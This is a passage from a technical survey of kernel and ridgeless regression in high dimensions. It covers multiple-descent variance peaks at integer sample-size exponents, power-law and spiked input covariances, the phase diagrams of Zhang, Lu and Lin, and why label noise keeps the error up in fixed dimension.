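*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) extends the staircase to other kernels and inputs, including the uniform distribution on the binary hypercube. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) summarises the two main conditions for this extension. The leading eigenfunctions must satisfy a bound on their higher moments, and fewer than n^(1−δ) eigenvalues must lie between d^(-δ)/n and d^δ/n. The second condition fails when κ is an integer, because the eigenvalues of degree κ, which are about as numerous as the samples, are then all of order 1/n.

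### Between integers the variance vanishes

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues on the cost of noise, σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*), gives the order of the variance. The strong directions are the polynomials up to degree ℓ, so k* is of order d^ℓ. The tail starts with about d^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ+1)! equal eigenvalues, so R_k* is of order d^(ℓ+1). Hence

V is of order σ²·(d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1)).

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, proved this as an upper bound for light-tailed inputs with independent, identically distributed coordinates. They could not assume independent features, and the hard part was bounding the eigenvalues of the low-degree kernel matrix from below. They left a matching lower bound open. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, proved one for the sphere, so the expression is the exact order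 in that case.

At κ = 1.5 we have ℓ = 1 and n = d^(3/2). Both terms are then d^(-1/2), and the variance is of order

σ²·d^(-1/2) = σ²·n^(-1/3).

At κ = 1.5, halving the variance requires the dimension to grow by a factor of 4 and the sample by a factor of 8. This is the best rate for κ between 1 and 2. At κ = 1.2, for instance, the first term is d^(-0.2), and the variance falls much more slowly. In general, for κ between consecutive integers ℓ and ℓ+1, the variance falls fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of n^(-1/(2ℓ+1)). This rate gets slower as ℓ grows. At κ = 2.5, halving the variance takes 32 times as many samples.

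### The peaks at the integers

If n is proportional to d^ℓ, the first term of the bound for κ just above ℓ and the second term of the bound for κ just below ℓ are both of order one. The bound therefore does not decay when κ is an integer. Liang and colleagues computed the variance for n = 5,000 over a range of dimensions and found several peaks where they had predicted them. For a fixed dimension, the variance can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as the amount of data grows, a pattern known as multiple descent.

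Misiakiewicz computed the exact limit. Let ψ = n/B_ℓ stay fixed as d grows, and let

ζ = γ_ℓ/h_ℓ

be the implicit ridge relative to the degree-ℓ part of the kernel. (The theorem also requires an explicit ridge, but it may be arbitrarily small.) The lower degrees no longer matter, because the fit learns them completely from a vanishing share of the samples. What remains is a regression on B_ℓ harmonics with about as many samples. Misiakiewicz shows that the eigenvalues of the matrix Y_ℓY_ℓᵀ/B_ℓ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as they would if its features were independent. The harmonics do depend on each other, but each is a polynomial of low degree, which limits the dependence enough.

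Misiakiewicz writes the variance as an integral over the Marchenko–Pastur law. The effective ridge gives the same function in a simpler form. With t = ν/λ_ℓ, where λ_ℓ = h_ℓ/B_ℓ here means the shared degree-ℓ eigenvalue,

ψ = 1/(1+t) + ζ/t and V = σ²/(ψ(1+t)² − 1).

Maximising V over the sample size gives a peak of height

(σ²/2)·(√(1 + 1/ζ) − 1) at n = (1+ζ)·B_ℓ.

Misiakiewicz places the peak at n = B_ℓ, which is accurate only if ζ is small. A weaker implicit ridge makes the peak higher, and its height diverges as ζ goes to zero. For the kernel exp(⟨x, x'⟩/d), ζ is 0.72 at degree one, 0.44 at degree two and 0.31 at degree three, and the peak height rises from 0.27σ² to 0.41σ² to 0.53σ².

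The next table compares the first two peaks with the valley between them for this kernel, using the effective-ridge formula with all degrees included.

| Sample size | V/σ² at d = 100 | V/σ² at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.72·d (linear peak) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| d^1.5 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.72·d² (quadratic peak) | 0.45 | 0.41 |

In 100 dimensions, the dip in variance between peaks is shallow, and it is shallower still at higher degrees. The number of harmonics of degree m is d^m/m! rather than d^m, so the peaks are closer together than the exponents suggest. At d = 100 and κ = 2.5, the variance is 0.40σ², so choosing κ halfway between two integers brings almost no benefit.

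Label noise is not the only thing these peaks amplify. Write F_ℓ² for the variance of the target's degree-ℓ part and F_>² for that of everything above it. The limiting excess risk is

F_ℓ²·b + (F_>² + σ²)·v + F_>²,

where v = V/σ² and b = (t/(1+t))²·(1+v) is the share of the degree-ℓ part that counts as error. The unlearned part F_>² enters in the same way as σ², since on a sample of this size nothing distinguishes it from noise. The error can therefore peak even with noise-free labels. For a purely quadratic target of variance 1 and n = 1.72·d noise-free samples, the excess risk is 1.27, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. Whether the total error shows a peak depends on ζ and on the ratio of F_ℓ² to F_>² + σ². If both are large, the falling bias hides the peak.

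For ℓ ≥ 2, Misiakiewicz proves this limit only for targets whose coefficients from degree ℓ upward are random. The staircase between integers holds for every fixed target.

### When the error vanishes with noisy labels

Suppose σ² is a positive constant and the variance of the target does not shrink as d grows. The excess risk of ridgeless regression then goes to zero if κ is not an integer and the target is a polynomial of degree below κ. Both conditions are necessary, except that the target may also have a higher-degree part whose variance goes to zero. The precise condition on κ is that n/d^ℓ diverges and n/d^(ℓ+1) vanishes. For example, if n = d²·log d, then κ is 2, but the estimator's variance still vanishes at the rate 1/log d.

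Liang and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that the error vanishes at every non-integer κ, with no limit on the degree of the target. The difference comes from their assumption that the target has the form f* = Tρ, where T is the kernel's integral operator and ρ is a function with bounded fourth moment. Each coefficient of f* is then an eigenvalue times the corresponding coefficient of ρ, and for isotropic inputs all eigenvalues except the one for the constant are at most of order 1/d. The variance of f* is therefore at most of order 1/d², so the target is even closer to a constant than one with a bounded RKHS norm.

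### A lower bound for rotation-invariant kernels

The staircase results rely on exact properties of the sphere and the hypercube. Donhauser and colleagues asked whether other input distributions, kernels or kernel scales could avoid the limit on the degree. Their lower bound covers inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z with arbitrary covariance Σ, where the coordinates of z are independent and either Gaussian or bounded. It also covers the projections of such inputs onto a sphere. The sample size again grows as the effective dimension raised to a power q, and the target must be bounded. The kernel may depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. This class includes neural tangent kernels and the kernels exp(−‖x−x'‖^a) with 0 < a ≤ 2.

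Under these conditions, the bias of the fit, with or without a ridge, stays at least as large as the error of the best polynomial approximation to f* of degree

2⌊2q⌋ in general, or ⌊2q⌋ on the sphere,

up to an arbitrarily small constant. (The brackets mean rounding down.) The proof compares the fit directly with a polynomial. With the inputs scaled by Tr(Σ), the inner products between a new input and all training inputs are at most of order n^(-1/(2q)), up to logarithms. Cutting off the Taylor series of the kernel after degree ⌊2q⌋ therefore changes each kernel value by less than 1/n. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay above a positive constant, which keeps the coefficients of the fit under control, so the n small changes add up to an error that vanishes. Off the sphere, the kernel also depends on ‖x‖², and expanding that dependence can double the degree.

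Adding up the changes ignores cancellation, so the bound is loose. At q = 1.5 it allows degree 6 in general and degree 3 on the sphere, while the staircase for isotropic inputs allows only degree 1. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge the gap; their aim was to show that the barrier does not depend on special distributions. They also prove the barrier for distance-based kernels with slowly decaying Fourier transforms, such as the Laplace kernel, in the limit where the kernel becomes infinitely flat, so choosing a very large bandwidth for these kernels does not avoid it.

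Their simulations suggest a barrier close to the staircase. They fitted noise-free samples of 2x_1³ with the Laplace kernel. For standard Gaussian inputs, 60% of this function's mean square comes from its linear part and the rest from its cubic part. As the dimension fell relative to the sample size, the fit first captured the linear part, then stopped improving for a while because the function has no quadratic part, and finally captured the cubic part. With 4,000 samples, isotropic and anisotropic inputs gave similar steps when their effective dimensions matched.

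If the target depends on only a few coordinates, removing the others lowers the effective dimension. In a housing data set with 372 examples and 107 features, the test error first fell and then rose as Donhauser and colleagues added features. The ridgeless fit did about as well as the fit with a ridge, so the rise probably came from bias.

Donhauser and colleagues conclude that the decay of the kernel's eigenvalues does not by itself determine whether the error vanishes. The kernels exp(−‖x−x'‖^a) support this, because the same barrier applies to all of them even though their eigenvalues decay at very different rates. The conclusion is right if "decay" means the rate at which the eigenvalues fall far out in the spectrum. In high dimension, that rate applies too far out to matter. As Barzilai and Shamir note, the power law of the neural tangent kernel begins only at indices beyond a power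 of d. The first few steps in the spectrum have heights of order d^(-m) for all these kernels, and these steps determine what can be learned from d^κ samples.

It doesn't follow that the eigenvalues carry too little information. On the sphere, Misiakiewicz proves that the test error has the same limit as in a linear model with independent Gaussian features of the same variances. The complete list of eigenvalues, together with the target's coefficients, therefore does determine the error. The barrier arises because rotation invariance gives every direction the same eigenvalue, so a function of one coordinate is as hard to learn as any other polynomial of its degree. (An uneven input covariance changes this, as the next section describes.)

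### Smoother targets and the phase diagram

Zhang, Lu and Lin ask how fast the error falls and whether any other method could do better. They measure the smoothness of the target by a number s ≥ 0, for which

Σ_i f_i²/λ_i^s

stays bounded as d grows. At s = 0 this requires only a bounded mean square, and at s = 1 a bounded RKHS norm. For inputs on the sphere and non-integer κ, the excess risk has the exact order

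d^(ℓ−κ) + d^(κ−ℓ−1) + d^(-(ℓ+1)s).

The first two terms are the variance. The third is the part of the target above degree ℓ, whose variance the smoothness condition limits to order λ^s, with λ ≈ d^(-(ℓ+1)). The fit also misses a fraction of about d^ℓ/n of the degree-ℓ coefficients, but the resulting error is never of larger order than the other terms.

A comparison with the best rate that any method can guarantee for targets of smoothness s divides the plane of κ and s into three regions. Interpolation is inconsistent, meaning that its error does not vanish, if s = 0 or κ is an integer. Otherwise it is optimal for s up to a threshold Γ(κ) and suboptimal above it:

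| κ | Γ(κ) |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | no limit |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 − κ |
| ℓ to ℓ + 0.5, with ℓ ≥ 1 | (κ − ℓ)/ℓ |
| ℓ + 0.5 to ℓ + 1, with ℓ ≥ 1 | (ℓ + 1 − κ)/(ℓ + 1) |

For κ > 0.5, the threshold is at most 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as κ grows. Smoother targets are easier to learn, but interpolation cannot benefit fully because its variance does not depend on the target. At κ = 1.5, the error never falls faster than d^(-1/2), however smooth the target.

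Any s > 0, like a bounded RKHS norm, forces the target towards a constant, since the variance of the target's non-constant part is at most of order d^(-s). Predicting the average of the training labels therefore has an error of order d^(-s) + 1/n. The rates at κ = 1.5 are below, with the best possible rate correct up to arbitrarily small powers of d.

| s | Ridgeless regression | Average label | Best possible |
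|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | d^(-0.2) | d^(-0.1) | d^(-0.2) |
| 0.25 | d^(-0.5) | d^(-0.25) | d^(-0.5) |
| 0.5 | d^(-0.5) | d^(-0.5) | d^(-0.5) |
| 1 | d^(-0.5) | d^(-1) | d^(-1) |
| 2 | d^(-0.5) | d^(-1.5) | d^(-1.5) |

At this κ, the interpolating fit is suboptimal exactly when s is above 1/2. Throughout that range, always predicting the average label gives a smaller error and achieves the best possible rate. Interpolation does better only for rougher targets, whose linear part shrinks slowly enough that learning it reduces the error.

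At κ = 1.5, ridgeless regression learns a linear target such as x_1 from noisy labels with an error of order d^(-1/2). The variance of x_1 stays at 1, so it meets the smoothness condition only at s = 0, which the diagram marks as inconsistent. But that classification applies to targets that keep a fixed amount of variance above degree ℓ, and x_1 has none.

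## Power-law inputs when samples grow as a power of the dimension

For isotropic inputs, a function of one coordinate is as hard to learn as any other polynomial of its degree. This no longer holds when the input variances are unequal. Rizzi and colleagues study this case for Gaussian inputs with s_j proportional to j^(-α), scaled so that Tr(Σ) = 1. Their kernel is h(⟨x, x'⟩), where h is a polynomial of fixed degree D, and the sample size is n = ψd^κ, with ψ and κ fixed as d grows. The target is a polynomial of degree at most D. This restriction loses little generality, because the kernel cannot fit higher-degree components, which act as noise.

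They insert the eigenvalues of the kernel, which are products of input variances, into the effective-ridge formulas for bias and variance. For α < 1, they prove that the formulas match the actual error up to a vanishing relative error. The proof uses the fact that, in this range, the eigenfunctions are polynomials in Gaussian variables, which limits their higher moments, and the inputs all have nearly the same length, so they share a common ridge. The lemmas assume a positive explicit ridge but use only its sum with the total variance of the weak features. That variance stays above a positive constant for α < 1 if h has terms of degree above κ, so the argument should also cover the ridgeless fit.

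### The threshold stays put while the eigenvalues spread out

For κ between two integers ℓ and ℓ+1, the degrees above ℓ act as a ridge of size ν ≈ γ_ℓ/n, as they do for isotropic inputs. Here γ_ℓ is the sum of the kernel's coefficients above degree ℓ. The size is the same because, for any α < 1, the eigenvalues of degree m still sum to about h_m, and nearly all of this sum comes from the many eigenvalues of order d^(-m).

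The power law changes which individual eigenvalues lie above the threshold. Comparing the largest and smallest eigenvalues of degree m, of order d^(-m(1−α)) and d^(-m), with 1/n shows that the fit learns a degree-m function of x_1 once n exceeds d^(m(1−α)), but needs more than d^m samples for the same function of x_d. Coordinates in between need intermediate sample sizes. For x_j with j ≈ d^b, the requirement is

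n ≈ d^(m(1−α+αb)).

### Noise still peaks at whole powers of the dimension

At integer κ, the fit learns the degree-κ eigenfunctions only partly. Write ν = ξd^(-κ), and let u be the product of the κ relative indices i_1/d, …, i_κ/d of a monomial. For almost all monomials the indices are distinct, and u behaves like a product of κ independent numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The fraction of the coefficient that the fit recovers is then

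L(u) = 1/(1 + ξu^α/(h_κ·κ!·(1−α)^κ)).

With E for the average over u, the equation for ξ and the variance are

ψ = γ_κ/ξ + E[L]/κ!,

V = σ²·τ/(1 − τ), with τ = E[L²]/(κ!·ψ).

Rizzi and colleagues write the averages as integrals over t = −ln u. The variance is a positive constant for every fixed ψ and goes to zero as ψ tends to zero or infinity, so it has one peak at each integer κ.

As α approaches 1, the factor (1−α)^κ goes to zero, and with it the peak. For κ = 1 and the exponential kernel exp(⟨x, x'⟩), the formulas give these maxima:

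| α | Height of the peak | Sample size at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27σ² | 1.72·d |
| 0.5 | 0.24σ² | 1.65·d |
| 0.9 | 0.09σ² | 1.6·d |

Moderate eigenvalue decay hardly lowers the peak. When α is close to 1, the limit is accurate only in enormous dimensions. For example, at α = 0.9 and d = 10,000, the effective dimension Tr(Σ)/s_1 is 15.7, but its leading-order formula d^(1−α)/(1−α) gives 25.1.

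Between integers the variance vanishes, at the rate d^(-g) with

g = min(κ − ℓ, ℓ + 1 − κ) for α ≤ 1/2,

g = min(κ − ℓ, ((1−α)/α)·(ℓ + 1 − κ)) for 1/2 < α < 1.

The first entry comes from the roughly d^ℓ eigenfunctions of degree ℓ, which the fit learns along with all the noise in those directions. The second comes from degree ℓ+1. If α is below 1/2, most of the error from noise at that degree comes from the many monomials with small eigenvalues, as in the isotropic case. If α is above 1/2, most of it comes from the monomials whose eigenvalues are near or above the threshold. There are about n·d^(-(ℓ+1−κ)(1−α)/α) of these, up to logarithms, and dividing by n gives the second entry.

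For α > 1/2, the variance falls fastest at κ = ℓ + 1 − α, where the two entries are equal and the rate is d^(-(1−α)), rather than halfway between two integers. So as α approaches 1, the valleys between the peaks become shallower, the peaks shrink, and the multiple-descent pattern fades. In simulations by Rizzi and colleagues without an explicit ridge, the variance at κ = 0.7 fell at the predicted rate, and at an integer κ it levelled off at the predicted constant.

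### Two kinds of target

To describe the bias, Rizzi and colleagues assume that the coefficient of the target on the eigenfunction with indices i_1, …, i_m is proportional to

(i_1·i_2⋯i_m)^(-ω).

Let F_m² be the variance of the degree-m part of the target. If ω > 1/2, the sum of the squared coefficients converges, so a fixed number of leading eigenfunctions account for almost all of F_m², however large d becomes. We call such a target aligned. If ω < 1/2, most of F_m² comes from monomials whose indices are all a sizeable fraction of d.

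For aligned targets, the bias is

B = (1/(1−τ))·Σ_{m > κ/(1−α)} F_m²,

provided that κ/(1−α) is not an integer. The fit learns the degree-m part at n ≈ d^(m(1−α)). For spread-out targets and integer κ,

B = (1/(1−τ))·(η·F_κ² + Σ_{m > κ} F_m²),

where η is the average of (1−L)² over the degree-κ part, weighted by the squared coefficients. These targets follow the isotropic staircase, with the degree-m part becoming learnable only at n ≈ d^m. Within the degree being learned, a larger ω still helps by lowering η.

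The restriction to a power law in ω makes the division look sharper than it is. For example, a target that depends on a coordinate near d^(1/2) falls between the two cases.

### Signal and noise costs come apart

With isotropic inputs, all eigenvalues of degree m cross the threshold together, so the fit learns the degree-m part of the target at the same sample size at which noise affects it most. Under a power law, the leading degree-m monomials cross early, and because there are few of them, learning them adds little variance. Most monomials of that degree cross only at n ≈ d^m, where they produce the usual variance peak.

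With α = 0.4, for example, the fit learns a quadratic function of x_1 from slightly more than d^1.2 samples, but the quadratic variance peak comes at n ≈ d². If the labels are noisy, raising n from d^1.5 towards d² increases the error, because the fit has already learned the target and the variance is still growing. Even without label noise, the factor 1/(1−τ) in the bias adds a similar peak if the target has a higher-degree part that the fit has not yet learned.

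### κ = 1.5 at three rates of decay

At κ = 1.5, the fit learns an aligned target up to the largest integer degree below 1.5/(1−α), and a spread-out target always up to degree 1. The next table gives these limits and the effective-ridge formulas' predictions for the exponential kernel at d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000. The last three columns show the fraction of the coefficient that the fit recovers on single eigenfunctions.

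| α | Highest aligned degree | Variance falls as | Variance here | x_1² | x_1³ | x_d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | d^(-0.5) | 0.02σ² | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 2 | d^(-0.5) | 0.03σ² | 89% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 3 | d^(-0.33) | 0.06σ² | 99% | 61% | 0.2% |

Raising α from 0 to 0.6 adds two degrees for an aligned target and roughly triples the noise error. The noise error also falls more slowly as the dimension grows. Halving it takes 8 times the dimension and about 23 times the samples at α = 0.6, compared with 4 times the dimension and 8 times the samples for isotropic inputs.

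The cubic entry at α = 0.6 shows how slowly the fit can approach its limit. The eigenvalue for x_1³ exceeds the threshold by a factor of order d^0.3, or about 16 at this dimension. The constant (1−α)³ = 0.064 offsets most of this factor, so the fit still misses more than a third of the coefficient.

### Which direction the target depends on

A single-index target f*(x) = g(⟨v, x⟩) depends on the input only through one direction v. Let ⟨v, x⟩ have variance 1, and let g_m² be the variance of the degree-m Hermite part of g. Rizzi and colleagues use these targets to restate the condition on ω in terms of the input space.

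If v points along x_1, the target is as aligned as possible. For α < 1, the bias is the sum of g_m² over m > κ/(1−α), divided by 1−τ. If v points along x_d, the bias at integer κ is

B = (1/(1−τ))·( g_κ²/(1 + h_κ·κ!·(1−α)^κ/ξ)² + Σ_{m > κ} g_m² ).

In this case, faster decay doesn't let the fit learn functions of higher degree, and it makes the constants worse. The variance of the last input, x_d, is about (1−α)/d instead of 1/d. So when the sample size is d raised to a non-integer power, the fit needs (1−α)^(-m) times as many samples to recover the same fraction of a degree-m function of x_d. For a quadratic function and α = 0.6, this means about six times as many samples.

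Most directions behave like neither extreme. Direction j contributes s_j·v_j² to the variance of ⟨v, x⟩. If v_j² is proportional to j^(-δ), this contribution falls as j^(-(α+δ)), which gives

ω = (α + δ)/2.

The target is therefore aligned exactly when α + δ > 1. A random v has δ = 0 on average, so a typical single-index target is spread out when α < 1. In that case, decay of the input covariance alone does not raise the degree that the fit can learn. At α = 0.4, for example, the target is aligned only if the squared components of v fall faster than j^(-0.6).

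In a simulation with α = 0.8, δ equal to 1 or 2, and a sample size proportional to d, the bias for a cubic g fell towards zero as d grew. With isotropic inputs, kernel regression could learn only the linear part of g from a sample of that size.

These single-index results depend on the conjecture that Hermite polynomials can stand in for the kernel's true eigenfunctions. Rizzi and colleagues support the conjecture with numerical diagonalisation of a cubic kernel at d = 35 and with learning curves for single-index targets.

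Taken literally, the conjecture is too strong, because it requires the exchange to multiply the target's variance below an eigenvalue threshold by a factor that tends to 1. A target equal to one Hermite polynomial usually has small components on eigenfunctions with lower eigenvalues, where the Hermite calculation gives exactly zero, so the two variances can't be related by such a factor. For the limits at α < 1, it would be enough for the difference between the two variances to tend to zero.

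### An earlier theorem without the conjecture

Wortsman and Loureiro had already proved the gain for aligned targets for their kernel built from Hermite polynomials, which needs no such conjecture. Their theorem covers α < 1 and requires that neither κ nor κ/(1−α) be an integer and that the explicit ridge ρ be positive. The fit recovers the usual fraction λ_β/(λ_β + ν) of each Hermite coefficient, with ν = (ρ + the total variance of the weak features)/n, and has degree at most κ/(1−α), rounded down. (As printed, the risk formula counts only the shortfall on the strong coefficients. The weak part of the target, which the fit does not learn, has to be added.)

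In their examples, learning the second Hermite polynomial of x_1 takes slightly more than d^(2(1−α)) samples, while learning the same polynomial of x_d takes slightly more than d² for every α. They also ran simulations with d = 100, a ridge of 0.01 and a target made of the first three Hermite polynomials of one coordinate. When the target depended on x_1, the error approached zero at α = 0.9 but quickly levelled off for isotropic inputs. When it depended on x_d, the error levelled off at the same value for all α.

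Wortsman and Loureiro conclude that isotropic inputs are the worst case and that decay can only help. This is true of the power of d that a given degree requires, but not of the constants, as the example of x_d shows, or of the noise error. Their theorem includes the noise error in a remainder of unspecified size, so it cannot show that for α > 1/2 this error often vanishes more slowly than in the isotropic case.

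### A few strong directions instead of a power law

A spiked covariance has two levels of variance. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, take d^a directions with variance d^b and give all the others variance 1, with a between 0 and 1 and b > 0. The target depends only on the strong directions. In their model the strong and the weak part of each input are both uniform on spheres, and the kernel is a smooth function of ⟨x, x'⟩/d. They define the effective dimension as

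d_eff = max(d^a, d^(1−b)).

They find that when n lies between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, the error converges to the variance of the part of the target above degree ℓ. This holds for any ridge from zero up to a constant. If b > 1 − a, the strong directions account for most of the input variance, and the fit does as well as if we had known in advance which directions matter.

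Both models follow the same rule. In the spiked model, Tr(Σ)/s_1 is of order d^a + d^(1−b), which is the order of d_eff. With a power law it is of order d^(1−α). In either case, the degree-m part of an aligned target becomes learnable at

n ≈ (Tr(Σ)/s_1)^m.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the spiked rule by fitting the neural tangent kernel at several spike strengths, with d = 1,024, 16 strong directions and a target of degree four. The error curves roughly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, and they crossed the error of the best degree-ℓ polynomial near log n/log d_eff = ℓ. The effective dimension is 1,024 without a spike, 128 at b = 0.3 and 16 at b = 0.6, so learning the quadratic part takes on the order of 1,000,000, 16,000 and 256 samples, respectively.

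The theorem needs an exception for noisy labels. Suppose the weak directions hold most of the input variance, n is proportional to d, and the target is zero. The d weak directions then produce the same variance peak as isotropic inputs, and the error stays above a positive multiple of σ². Yet n ≈ d can lie well inside a range where the theorem gives zero error. For example, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the range for ℓ = 1 runs from about d^0.7 to d^1.4. Here too, bias and variance change at different sample sizes, with the bias dropping at powers of d_eff and the variance peaking at n ≈ d.

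Ba and co-authors also studied kernel ridge regression with a spiked covariance, in a 2024 paper that Wortsman and Loureiro cite. For a single strong direction of variance d^b, with b < 1, the rule above gives n ≈ d^(m(1−b)) for a kernel to learn a degree-m function of that direction. If the sample size is proportional to d, b must be at least about 1 − 1/m, so a cubic function needs a variance of at least about d^(2/3).

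### Above α = 1, more data does not remove the noise

For α > 1, the kernel exponent p equals α, up to logarithmic factors in the eigenvalues. As for any such power law, df2/n tends to 1 − 1/α, and the variance of the ridgeless fit is

V = C·σ²·(α − 1),

with a constant C that depends on neither ψ nor κ. So with noisy labels the error stays up however fast n grows relative to d, as long as the kernel's degree is high enough for an exact fit. Rizzi and colleagues include C because they know the eigenvalues only up to constant factors. Their appendix drops it and obtains σ²(α − 1). The two sides of α = 1 fit together, since the variance tends to zero from both.

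The logarithms slow the variance's convergence to its limit. In the earlier example, they lowered the average exponent of the quadratic eigenvalues to 0.88α. For α = 1.5, this suggests a variance of about 0.32σ² at sample sizes in the thousands, compared with a limit of 0.5σ².

The ridgeless result for α > 1 has not been proved. The argument for the error formulas needs the variance of the weak features plus the explicit ridge to stay above a positive constant. For α > 1, that variance goes to zero as n grows, so Rizzi and colleagues can only sketch the argument with a fixed ridge. The exact constant may also be wrong, because many weak features are products such as x_1x_j, whose size depends on x_1, so the training inputs do not all get the same implicit ridge. This kind of dependence changed the constant for the kernel min(x, x').

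### What a fixed ridge buys and what it costs

Adding a constant ridge ρ to the kernel matrix raises the threshold from about n^(-α) to ρ/n. Only about (n/ρ)^(1/α) eigenvalues then exceed it, and dividing by n gives a variance of order

σ²·n^(-1+1/α),

up to logarithms. At α = 2, the noise error falls as n^(-1/2) instead of staying constant. In return, the fit learns the signal more slowly:

| Target | Bias without a ridge | Bias with a fixed ridge |
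|---|---|---|
| ω < 1/2 | misses degrees κ and above | misses degrees above κ/α |
| 1/2 < ω < α + 1/2 | n^(-(2ω−1)) | n^(-(2ω−1)/α) |
| ω > α + 1/2 | n^(-2α) | n^(-2) |

The rates for ω > 1/2 hold up to logarithmic factors and match the classical ones for a kernel exponent p = α and a target exponent q = 2ω − 1. For spread-out targets, the ridgeless fit learns the degree-m part once n exceeds d^m by a factor of any small power of d. With noise-free labels, a fixed ridge only hurts, because it raises the requirement to about d^(mα) samples. At α = 2, learning the quadratic part takes about d⁴ samples with the ridge and slightly more than d² without it.

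Single-index targets are easier to learn when α > 1. A random direction v gives ω = α/2, which is above 1/2, so the bias vanishes without special alignment. A target that depends on x_1 reaches the fastest rates, n^(-2α) without a ridge and n^(-2) with one. Only targets along directions close to the last coordinate remain hard, and these targets must vary steeply. For example, at α = 1.5 and d = 1,000, the standard deviation of x_d is about 0.0035, so a function of x_d with variance 1 must change by about 1 when x_d changes by 0.0035.

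The predicted rates for single-index targets are less well supported here than for α < 1. The proof that the kernel's features are close to Hermite polynomials does not apply, because Tr(Σ²) no longer goes to zero. The support comes from simulations, in which the bias at α = 1.5 followed the predicted rates with and without a ridge.

If the conjecture holds, a fixed ridge gives a bias and a variance that are both of order n^(-(α−1)/α) for random directions. According to the formulas of Cui and colleagues, the best possible ridge achieves the same rate when the labels are noisy.

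## Why noise keeps the error up in fixed dimension

If the input dimension d and the kernel stay fixed, more data does not remove the error caused by label noise. The kernel's smoothness and the dimension determine the exponent p in λ_i ∝ i^(-p), and p is above 1 for every standard kernel. The error caused by noise therefore approaches σ²(p − 1), which is positive.

### The exponents of common kernels

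The Sobolev space H^s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. It is an RKHS if and only if s > d/2. For inputs spread evenly over a bounded region, Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, give its kernel exponent as

p = 2s/d.

This follows from counting frequencies. A kernel with this space shrinks waves of frequency ω by a factor of order ω^(-2s). About ω^d waves have a frequency below ω, so the i-th lowest frequency is of order i^(1/d) and its eigenvalue is of order i^(-2s/d).

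Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, compute the Fourier transform of the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x−x'‖). It is proportional to (1 + ‖ω‖²/c²)^(-(d+1)/2), so s = (d+1)/2 and

p = 1 + 1/d.

The remaining error from noise is therefore about σ²/d. The neural tangent kernel of a network with ReLU activations (max(x, 0)) has the same exponent on a d-dimensional sphere, and Mallinar and colleagues report that this error falls as 1/d for both kernels. The Laplace kernel is the roughest commonly used member of the Matérn family, whose smoothness parameter a gives s = a + d/2 and p = 1 + 2a/d. The table compares the Laplace kernel (a = 1/2) with the smoother Matérn kernel at a = 5/2.

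| d | p, Laplace | Noise error, Laplace | p, Matérn 5/2 | Noise error, Matérn 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | σ² | 6 | 5σ² |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5σ² | 3.5 | 2.5σ² |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33σ² | 2.67 | 1.67σ² |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.2σ² | 2 | σ² |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1σ² | 1.5 | 0.5σ² |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01σ² | 1.05 | 0.05σ² |

These values rest on treating the kernel's features as independent, so the constants are only estimates. The last row describes a limit far beyond any realistic sample size, because in 100 dimensions the power law starts very far out in the spectrum. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so it has no finite exponent, and the formula predicts that its noise error diverges.

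A simpler interpolation rule shows why the error falls like 1/d. It divides the input region into simplices (triangles when d = 2) with training inputs at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each one. Each prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 labels, and the noise variance, averaged over the simplex, is 2σ²/(d+2). The number of labels in each prediction grows with d but not with n, so adding data in a fixed dimension does not reduce this variance.

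### Too smooth to return between noisy points

The smallest-norm fit returns to the target too slowly after each noisy label for its error to vanish, as a comparison of norms shows.

In d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbouring inputs is of order n^(-1/d). One way to fit the noise is to put a bump of that width at every training input. A bump of width b and height 1 has derivatives of order b^(-s) on a region of volume b^d, so its squared Sobolev norm is of order b^(d−2s). The n bumps together have a squared norm of order

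n·n^((2s−d)/d) = n^(2s/d) = n^p.

The smallest-norm fit cannot have a larger norm than this, up to constants. That leaves about n^(p−1) per training input, which is too little for spikes much narrower than n^(-1/d) at most of the inputs. The fit therefore stays away from the target in a ball of radius about n^(-1/d) around each of a fixed fraction of the inputs. The number of balls is proportional to n and each has a volume of order 1/n, so the total error does not shrink as n grows.

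Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) make this argument rigorous in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. They first bound the smallest norm using bumps. They then show that a fixed fraction of the training inputs have a substantial label error and no very close neighbour. Finally, they use a Sobolev inequality to limit how much a function can change within a small ball, given its norm there. Since the balls around these inputs are disjoint, the function's norms on them cannot add up to more than its total norm, so it changes little in most of them.

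The argument also holds when the norm is not exactly minimal. If the norm is at most A times the minimum, the lower bound on the error is multiplied by a factor that depends on A but not on n. For the Laplace kernel's space in three dimensions (s = 2), this factor is A^(-6). A fit with twice the minimum norm could have 1/64 of the error, because its spikes can be a quarter as wide. Consistency requires A to grow without limit as n increases.

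Their theorem also extends beyond kernels to the Sobolev spaces W^(k,r), which measure derivatives up to order k by the integral of their r-th power, for any finite r ≥ 1. Only r = 2 gives an RKHS. For other values of r, the smallest-norm fit is not a linear function of the labels and has no closed form to analyse. The theorem also allows a wide range of loss functions and noise whose variance depends on the input. So the failure does not come from the squared loss or the Hilbert-space norm.

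### What the proofs cover

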